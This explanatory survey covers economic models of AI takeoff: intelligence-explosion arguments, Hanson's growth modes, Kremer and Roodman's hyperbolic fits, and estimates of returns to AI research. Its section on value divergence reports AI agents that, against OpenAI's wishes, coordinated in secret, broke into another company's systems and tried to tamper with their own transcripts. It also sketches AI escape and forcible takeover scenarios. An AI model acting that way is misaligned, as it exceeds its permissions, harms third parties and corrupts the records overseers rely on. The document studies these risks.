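# Economic models of AI takeoff and the divergence of AI values from human values

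## What takeoff speed and value divergence mean

AI takeoff is the change from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that change happens. Value divergence is a difference between what AI systems act to bring about and what humans want. Researchers study the two together because people can more easily correct a mistake in a system's aims while its abilities grow slowly. Most of the formal models come from growth economics, where the central puzzle is closely related. Each new idea can help people find the next one, but it can also leave fewer easy ideas to find.

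### Good's argument

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces this worry to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959 and gave its best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

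The usual quotation from Good omits two claims that Gizmodo's account of the paper includes. He thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make only on the condition that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he also said it was more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecasting but not against the mechanism he proposed.

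Good's "unquestionably" is still too strong. His reasoning shows that a good machine can lead to a better one, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose the first machine improves on itself by 10%, its successor by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but ability levels off about 21% above where it began.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on the software version, in which better algorithms alone drive the acceleration, because a company can use an improved system for further research almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They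 judge that the productivity gains from automated AI research are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. AI researchers at large remain divided over whether one is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### Takeoff in capabilities and takeoff in the economy

People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff often measure different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, compares two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades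 or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic growth. Under his 2018 test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

"Slow" is misleading here, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas at today's rate of roughly 3% a doubling takes 23 years. If growth rises over four years from 12% to 18%, 22% and then 30%, output ends at 2.1 times its starting level, and the takeoff counts as slow even if a year of 100% growth comes later. If the year of 100% growth comes right after decades of 3% growth, the takeoff is fast, because output grew by less than 13% in the previous four years.

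Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied a general version of the test to estimates of past world output. He checked whether output had ever doubled over one period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though the records for the earlier case are sparser.

The test can also classify a smooth technological advance as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI may be too small a part of the economy to move the total until shortly before it becomes the larger part. A reply to the post gives an example in which AI and human work are interchangeable, so total output is the sum of the two. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within one year when AI output starts the year equal to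 human output: with each at 100, the total goes from 200 to 400. Over the preceding four years, AI output rose from about 1 to 100, which, together with ordinary growth in human output, carried the total just past a doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only a third of human output. That is too early for any four-year doubling to have happened, so the takeoff is fast.

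AI capabilities and economic output can grow at very different rates. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the test, Christiano had characterised the fast view as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who holds the fast view, rejected that description. His main expectation was growth of about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, with regulation and slow adoption keeping measured output on trend until then. On that account, the fastest takeoff would not show up in economic statistics. Conversely, Sarma and colleagues note that businesses could adopt modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes greatly without any leap in capability.

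### Linear, exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Most takeoff models describe the shape of a curve. In the table, four quantities start at 1 and each follows a different rule.

| Growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential | Double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Super-exponential | Add the square of the current level each year | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 |
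| Singular | Double after 2 years, then after 1, then after ½, and so on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | No finite value |

Linear growth slows in percentage terms, from 100% in the first year to 25% in the fourth. Exponential growth stays at the same percentage each year. In the super-exponential row, the percentage rises from 100% to 200%, 600% and 4,200%.

The singular row shows a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and Ord (2026) retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI did the work of speeding up computers, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the researchers and halve the wait for the next doubling. Waits of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. At year 3 this curve is at 4 while the super-exponential one is at 42, but singular growth can lag behind faster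 early growth for most of its course and still overtake it at the end.

Economists usually write the rule as a single equation,

Ȧ = k·Aᵖ

where A is the level of technology, Ȧ its rate of change, k a constant and p the growth exponent. (Ord and several other writers call this exponent r, a letter that also stands for a different quantity, the returns to research.) Growth is linear when p is 0, exponential when p is 1 and singular whenever p exceeds 1. With p = 2, k = 1 and a starting level of 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which gives 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and no value at all at one year.

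This equation cannot produce growth that is super-exponential yet finite at every date, which Ord regards as a serious defect. The super-exponential row of the table follows the same squaring rule as the p = 2 example, but the improvement arrives once a year, and after four years the level is 1,806 instead of infinite. The two cases differ in generation time, the time needed to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Ord proves that growth in such a stepwise process reaches a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten it without limit. He therefore treats super-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal case.

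Some models reach infinity, but they are not predictions that this will happen, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it will. Their curves may describe a stretch of progress well and then fail as limits set in, as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later levels off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) rules out infinite output on physical grounds but allows for a strong acceleration. "Explosive growth", a common phrase among economists, is a weaker claim than infinite growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses it to mean growth about ten times faster than today's, and cites a threshold of 30% a year, at which output doubles every 2.6 years.

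### Production, ideas and shoes

A production function is a rule that gives the output for any combination of inputs. A bakery's would give the number of loaves for so many bakers, ovens and sacks of flour; a country's would use labour, capital (machines and buildings) and the level of technology. Growth economists write a second production function for ideas, with researchers and existing knowledge as its inputs. The version behind most takeoff models is the one Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which Ord writes as

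Ȧ = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 41%. The exponent β is positive and allows for ideas getting harder to find.

If both exponents are 1 and 100 researchers add one point of technology a year, technology grows by 10% when it stands at 10 and by 5% when it stands at 20. Restoring 10% growth then takes 200 researchers. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Research produces the growth, but steady growth needs ever more research effort. In Jones's account, human population growth supplied the extra effort. AI could supply it much faster, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more digital researchers. Progress then accelerates if the returns to research, r, exceed 1.

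Inputs also differ in how well one can stand in for another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero: 1,000 left shoes and 10 right shoes make 10 pairs. For less extreme cases economists use the formula

Y = (½aˢ + ½bˢ)^(1/s)

where a and b are the two inputs, Y is the output and the elasticity is 1/(1 − s). Start with 10 of each, so that output is 10, then raise a to 1,000 and leave b alone. Output rises to about 20 if the elasticity is 0.5, to 100 if it is 1 and to about 300 if it is 2. At 0.5 no quantity of a, however large, lifts output above 20.

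If a is machine work and b is human work, the example captures much of the economists' disagreement about AI. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, an elasticity of 1 or less in models of this kind means that accumulating machines cannot sustain growth unless technology also makes labour more productive. Above 1, accumulating machines can be enough, although the exact threshold may be somewhat higher. AI that could do every essential task would turn machines from complements of human work into substitutes for it.

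The effect of AI on economic growth also depends on which work it automates. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the models and found that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically, but automating research may not transform the economy by itself. AI capabilities could therefore take off without economic output doing the same.

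### The main camps

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* classifies the best-known positions on takeoff. Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump in ability and an intelligence explosion, with no significant economic doublings on the way. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion without the jump, with the economy completing doublings that each take about a year as the explosion proceeds. The economist Robin Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks or months, without a jump or an intelligence explosion.

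Sarma and colleagues describe two more cautious groups. Believers in persistent bottlenecks think superintelligence could come a decade or more after research is fully automated. Economic sceptics accept that capabilities may advance quickly but expect regulation, reorganisation and physical construction to hold back the economy.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a similar split among economists, between those who expect explosive growth and those who expect bottlenecks to limit it. Some economists do not choose between the two. For example, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work through modest, substantial and extreme scenarios to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

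### Different values and the use of force

An AI system's values have diverged from human values if it works towards something other than what people want, even if it can describe what they want perfectly. Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals match those of the people it should serve. Those people may be few, so an AI that faithfully carries out its owner's wishes can still act against everyone else's.

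AI values can also diverge from human values to different degrees. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Against OpenAI's wishes, agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might go further and keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain and that act against human interests.

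A forcible transition is a transfer of control from humans to AI systems by force, threat or theft. Control can also pass peacefully and legally. Owners, officials and voters might hand over one decision after another because AI systems decide better or more cheaply, and AI systems might acquire property through ordinary purchases. Either process could leave people with little say.

How fast AI advances, how far its values differ from human values and how violently control changes hands are therefore separate questions. A fast takeoff with well-aligned systems could bring medical cures years or decades early, a benefit that Chan and colleagues list. A slow takeoff could still end badly if institutions gradually gave up their functions and could not take them back. Differing values need not lead to war, since people with opposed aims trade and share courts every day, and bargaining theory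 helps explain when such arrangements hold. War could also break out even if AI systems were perfectly obedient. Chan and colleagues describe a state that uses an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who attack first because they see it coming.

A faster takeoff leaves less time to discover and repair a divergence in values, and a wider gap in ability changes what the stronger side can expect to gain by fighting. An estimate of the overall danger therefore has to use conditional probabilities. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance, serious divergence a 40% chance if takeoff is fast, and a forcible transition a 25% chance if both have happened would put the chance of all three at 5%. Someone who agrees about the takeoff but puts each of the other two figures at 90% would get about 40%.

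## What the history of economic growth suggests about the next acceleration

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Growth has sped up over the long run, but people disagree about how. Humanity may have passed through a few long phases, each with its own steady growth rate, or growth may have accelerated continuously as the economy got larger.

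### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted a series of "modes", phases in which output doubles at regular intervals, to estimates of world output since two million BC. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian DeLong (1998), who inferred early incomes from population growth. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as a reference point for the time before humans.

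| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144 times |

He extrapolated by assuming that the next mode would outpace industry by as much as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is 329 weeks, and dividing that by 144 gives 2.3 weeks for the next mode. The other two ratios give 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would become several million times larger within a year.

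The close agreement among the three ratios depends on treating industry as a single mode, and one of the ratios describes brains. Hanson also tried adding the modes together. That version fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it split the industrial era into a mode that doubled every 58 years and another that doubled every 15. The step between those two is only fourfold, and if the next step is also fourfold, the next doubling time is about four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) announced an earlier fit that gave a range from one month to four years. The answer therefore changes about a hundredfold depending on whether the industrial revolution is counted as one transition or two.

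The world economy has not yet doubled in 6.3 years, the doubling time of the industrial mode in Hanson's preferred fit. In that fit, the industrial mode grows into the economy so gradually that it only catches up with the old economy in 2020. Hanson's formula implies that output should by then have been doubling every 12 or 13 years, but it took 19. DeLong's figures include an allowance for better products that Roodman's leave out, but this would explain only part of the gap.

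Hanson tested the method by fitting his models to data up to 1900 and predicting the twentieth century. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the 37-fold increase in his data, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. That version put the industrial takeover around 2060 instead of 2020, but its industrial doubling time was nearly the same. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. Indeed, if modes last for a similar number of doublings of world output, his preferred version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Using the brain-growth era as the guide gives 2072.

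The foraging figure is the weakest, because only two of Hanson's 54 data points come from before 10,000 BC. One of them, a population of half a million around 750,000 BC, probably comes from an arithmetic error. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, multiplied the inhabited area by the population density given in the original source and got 9.65 million. The source's author readily assumed there had been an error when Roodman wrote to them.

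### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains the acceleration without separate growth modes. It combines Thomas Malthus's view that population grows until technology can support no more people with economist Simon Kuznets's view that more people means more potential inventors. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it, so a larger population can produce more ideas without each person getting less from them.

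In the simplest version of his model, output is

Y = A·pᵅ

where A is the level of technology and p is population. Land is fixed, so α is below 1 and extra workers add less and less. Suppose α is two-thirds and population always adjusts to keep income per person at the same low level. A 1% improvement in technology then supports about 3% more people. Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of how many others there are, so technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Population therefore grows at the rate

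ṗ/p = g·p/(1 − α)

When a population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's toy model of computer speeds. Writers on economic history call this curve hyperbolic. It is a case of singular growth, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended such a curve, presumably as a joke, to an infinite world population on Friday 13 November 2026.

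Kremer's population figures follow the rule surprisingly well until recently. Across his full sample, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people. That relationship predicts growth of 0.95% a year after 1920, when there were 1.8 billion people, and actual growth was 0.92%. For the 1980s it predicts 2.3%, but actual growth was 1.8%.

The ancient part of the record is much less reliable. According to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay that examines several archaeological datasets, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The apparent acceleration before 1500 also depends heavily on the figure for the year 1. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037%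 a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the year 1 figure is changed to 255 million, growth instead falls from 0.042% to 0.034%.

Kremer anticipated part of this objection. He argued that random errors would tend to hide a link between population and growth, and he found similar results with three other published population series. But Roodman points out that scholars copied and adjusted one another's figures, so agreement between the series is weak evidence that any of them is right. The essay concludes that a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. A detailed reply beneath it accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to settle the matter, but still favours continuous acceleration. It argues that a model with three separate modes has more parameters to adjust and is a bad fit for the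 better records after 1500.

Kremer also used a test that depends less on estimates of ancient populations. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order by size. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. Chance alone would put the four inhabited regions in that order one time in 24.

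This comparison supports the link between population and invention, but it covers only four places, which had different soils, climates and animals. Kremer's simple model also gets some population densities wrong. When he set it to match the Old World's density, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, but the estimate he used was 0.36.

### Roodman's statistical fit

Roodman applied the idea of a single accelerating process to total output instead of population, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 prices. Stated informally, his equation is

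growth rate = s·yᴮ + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s is a constant and δ allows for steady losses such as depreciation. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. At zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the first term by 46%. It corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.55, well above the threshold of 1 for singular growth.

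Roodman's model improves on earlier work mainly by including random shocks. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards, so one early accident can alter all later history. Roodman simulated 10,000 such histories from the same starting point, and actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. Under the fitted equation, infinite output is practically certain, although he had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. The median date is 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way that assumes the equation is correct.

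When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when he added the data preceding each date. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than a smooth curve with ordinary random shocks would suggest, which favours Hanson's account. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower than both Roodman's curve and Hanson's preferred fit predict.

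Growth in the richest countries is even harder to reconcile with continuous acceleration. Output per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with little change in pace. Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be so steady. Their standard models produce steady growth because they assume that some input, such as technology or labour, grows at a fixed rate. If every input depends on output, growth in these models typically either accelerates without limit or dies out. He therefore thinks the past two centuries could be a temporary departure from the long trend, although they are hard to dismiss because they are the best-measured part of the record.

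### How the loop broke and how machines could restore it

Kremer's model can explain part of the slowdown. Population cannot adjust instantly to better technology, because children take years to raise. As technological progress sped up, population growth could not keep up, and incomes rose. At low incomes, extra money had led to more surviving children, but at high incomes parents had fewer children, partly because their time had become more valuable and they spent more on education. Economists call this shift the demographic transition. By Roodman's figures, the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

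From then on, rising incomes no longer made the number of inventors grow faster. Kremer's rule predicts that today's population of 8 billion would grow by more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is about 1%. In Jones's semi-endogenous growth model, this eventually slows economic growth because research effort no longer rises fast enough.

Machines that could do the work of people would again let output increase the supply of workers and inventors, because a factory can turn output into more machines without waiting for a generation to grow up. Roodman gives a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, produces one unit of output, and invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, investment is four times as large, so each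 input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth. The example assumes that output can buy more labour, which is no longer true of people but could be true of AI systems and robots.

Better machines alone have not been enough to accelerate growth so far. Kremer considered whether technology might have accelerated by itself, with each advance making the next come faster regardless of population. To match the historical record, such a model would need a growth exponent of about 4. The doubling of technology after the Second World War should then have made technological progress eight times as fast, but no speedup close to that occurred. If Kremer is right that the past acceleration came from having more people, AI would have to increase the number of effective researchers, not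 just give existing ones better tools, to bring that acceleration back.

### Why the record gives neither a date nor a cause

The year in which hyperbolic growth reaches infinity depends heavily on which series a researcher fits and where it starts.

| Fit | Series | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population since AD 1 | 2026 |
| Hanson's hyperbolic comparison | Output since 2 million BC | 2004 |
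| Roodman, preferred | Output since 10,000 BC | 2047 |
| Roodman, longer series | Output since 1 million BC | 2041 or 2060 |
| Roodman, population | Population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |
| Roodman, income | Output per person since 10,000 BC | Before 6600 BC |

Roodman's dates are medians. The two for the longer series differ only because one uses output for every year after 1950 and the other uses output for every tenth year. The method clearly fails in the last row, where the typical simulated history reaches infinite income thousands of years before anyone invented writing. Roodman had warned that his equation suits total output better than income per person, but the result shows how badly the method can go wrong on a series that, like total output, looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

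None of these equations includes AI. Hanson and Roodman both bring it up for reasons outside their models. Hanson points to computer hardware, which had been doubling every year or two for decades, while AI seems to Roodman the most plausible route to another economic explosion. Roodman also shows that a similar model can end in collapse. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output shot up, exhausted them and fell to zero.

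There is reason to take another acceleration seriously even without the fitted curves. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the industrial revolution than in the much longer foraging and farming eras, whether the change came smoothly or in a jump. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that people who distrust every detailed model should still give explosive growth some probability, because growth has risen greatly before and nobody fully understands why. How much of that probability to attribute to AI depends on whether machines can take over research and production, which has no precedent in past accelerations.

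## The feedback loop in AI software research

If AI systems did the work of AI researchers, every improvement in software would also enlarge the research workforce. Whether progress then sped up would depend on which grew faster, the workforce or the difficulty of finding new ideas. In a slightly modified version of Jones's equation, the answer depends on a single number, the returns to research.

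### From Jones's equation to a threshold

Jones wrote his equation for a whole economy:

Ȧ = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

For AI research, let A be software efficiency, meaning how much work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power (usually called compute), and let L be the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

Ȧ/A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

λ accounts for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes", and β accounts for the growing scarcity of easy ideas, which they call "fishing out". Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate a fixed workforce can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves, and if β is 0.5, it falls to 71% of what it was.

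As long as the researchers are human, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI can do all of the research, L depends on the software. Suppose that efficiency doubles, so that each digital researcher needs half as much compute. The same chips can then run twice as many of them. With C for the stock of compute,

L = C·A

and the growth rate becomes

Ȧ/A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

If nobody adds chips, δ·C^λ is constant. The growth rate then rises with efficiency if λ is larger than β, so progress accelerates, and progress slows if λ is smaller. Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, so progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

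In this model, the growth exponent, for which Ord uses the same letter, is 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point as the returns to research, but the two usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns to research are 1.5 and the growth exponent is 1.2.

### What r does to the pace of progress

The arithmetic is simplest when β is 1, because each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). In the table, the first doubling always takes six months.

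| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2, 13.8 | 15 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.5, the whole infinite series of doublings takes only 3.4 times as long as the first one, so all the doublings after the tenth fit into a few weeks. This growth is singular, meaning that efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time, so it could describe only part of the real course of progress. At r = 0.7, progress never stops, but the first ten doublings take nine times as long as they do at r = 1.5.

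If β is 1 in this example, an r of 1.5 requires λ to be 1.5, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, the opposite of stepping on toes. An r of 1.5 is also possible with λ at 1 and β at two-thirds. Each doubling then takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and the total time for all the doublings is 4.8 times the length of the first. How sharply progress accelerates therefore depends on the difference between λ and β, while r determines only whether it accelerates.

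Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a case in which software is doubling every month when AI first fully automates research. They set λ at 1, so at r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they think is roughly comparable to the current rate of improvement from software and hardware together.

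### From Yudkowsky's argument to a simulation

Yudkowsky made an economic case for the loop in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), he drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue for an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

Eth and Davidson tried to narrow the question with data from machine learning. They explain the mechanism with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double its own efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two of these researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. The pace stays steady if it takes four papers, twice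 as many as the first doubling. Eth and Davidson then compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and concluded that r was probably above 1.

Davidson and Houlden went on to simulate how far and how fast such a process would run. Their starting point is AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute fixed and draw three uncertain quantities at random:

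- the immediate speed-up in software progress, between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8;
- the returns to research, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2;
- the room left for improvement, between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and at least ten years at about 20%. For compression into four months, their estimates are about 40% and 10%. These years of progress combine software and hardware gains at recent rates. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, three such years equal six years of software progress.

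The immediate speed-up contributes more to these results than the feedback loop. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, one year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. In the median case, the loop adds little. Davidson and Houlden assume that λ is 0.6 and that labour accounts for only half of the research input. Under these assumptions, with r at 1.2, the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software nears its limits, so it drops below 1 after a sixth of the available doublings.

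The estimate of the immediate speed-up relies heavily on judgement. Five AI researchers' estimates of how much such systems would accelerate AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. A simple formula gave a 15-fold speed-up for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

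The limits of software are even harder to estimate. In a discussion of the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the author accepted that it was fair to criticize the simulation because uncertainty about these limits is far wider than it allows. A wider range of limits would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

### How researchers estimate r

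When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. If efficiency doubles every two years and the number of researchers doubles every three, r is 1.5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this ratio with statistical methods that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. The chess program Stockfish, for example, improved gradually for years and then jumped in strength in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks.

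Estimates of r depend on what counts as research effort, and better statistics can't settle that choice. For chess programs, it could be the few people who work on the leading projects or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrow group usually grows faster while a field is young, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r. Suppose efficiency doubles every three years, the narrow group every two, and the broad group every four. Then r is 0.67 using the narrow group and 1.33 using the broad one.

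Erdil and colleagues also report that in many practical cases no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that effort has no effect. Everyone accepts that effort has some effect, so the data are often too weak to reveal even an undisputed relationship.

Their estimates for software nevertheless tend to be above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises them as about 1.25 across several kinds of software. Davidson and Houlden cite about 1.4 for computer vision, where the data are best.

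In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same approach to three areas of AI, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, and its 90% credible interval, 1.1 to 3.2, is the only one entirely above 1. The other two intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7.

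Paper counts miss ideas that come from neighbouring fields. For example, most language models use "residual connections", which pass information past some layers of a network and owe much to computer vision research. If research effort grew more slowly in those neighbouring fields than in the field being studied, the true r is higher than the estimate.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure of inputs, the growth of staff and compute at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, which implies an r of about 0.96. This estimate may also be too low, because the measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly. But it shows that a reasonable change of data can move r across the threshold.

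These figures all come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and some of the progress credited to better ideas may have required more compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of compute but relatively small ones at low levels. Ho and Whitfill estimate that all their values of r could fall below 1 if compute stopped growing. This depends on how well extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

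Davidson and Houlden adjust for several of these problems one at a time. They start with 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems. Improvements made after the main training run raise it to 4. Slower growth in compute for experiments lowers it to 3, and a fixed scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7. They subtract another 0.5 because returns will probably worsen before AI automates research fully. The final figure, 1.2, is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions happen to cancel. If they had started with 1.2, the same steps would have ended at about 1.

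### How soon the pace would increase tenfold

Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply if nothing else held progress back. They averaged the estimates for the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total if the first takes 4.5 months, an estimate of the current rate.

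The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matched expert researchers, a single company could run the equivalent of millions of them. Davidson and Houlden expect that the pace would jump at that point, before the feedback loop had any effect.

The calculation is generous in another respect, because a λ of 1.40 again means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ho and Whitfill describe exponents above 1 as unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable. But the time needed for a tenfold increase depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio. The table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ.

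| Exponents | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' averages | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 months |
| Same r, no stepping on toes | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.82 | 23 months |
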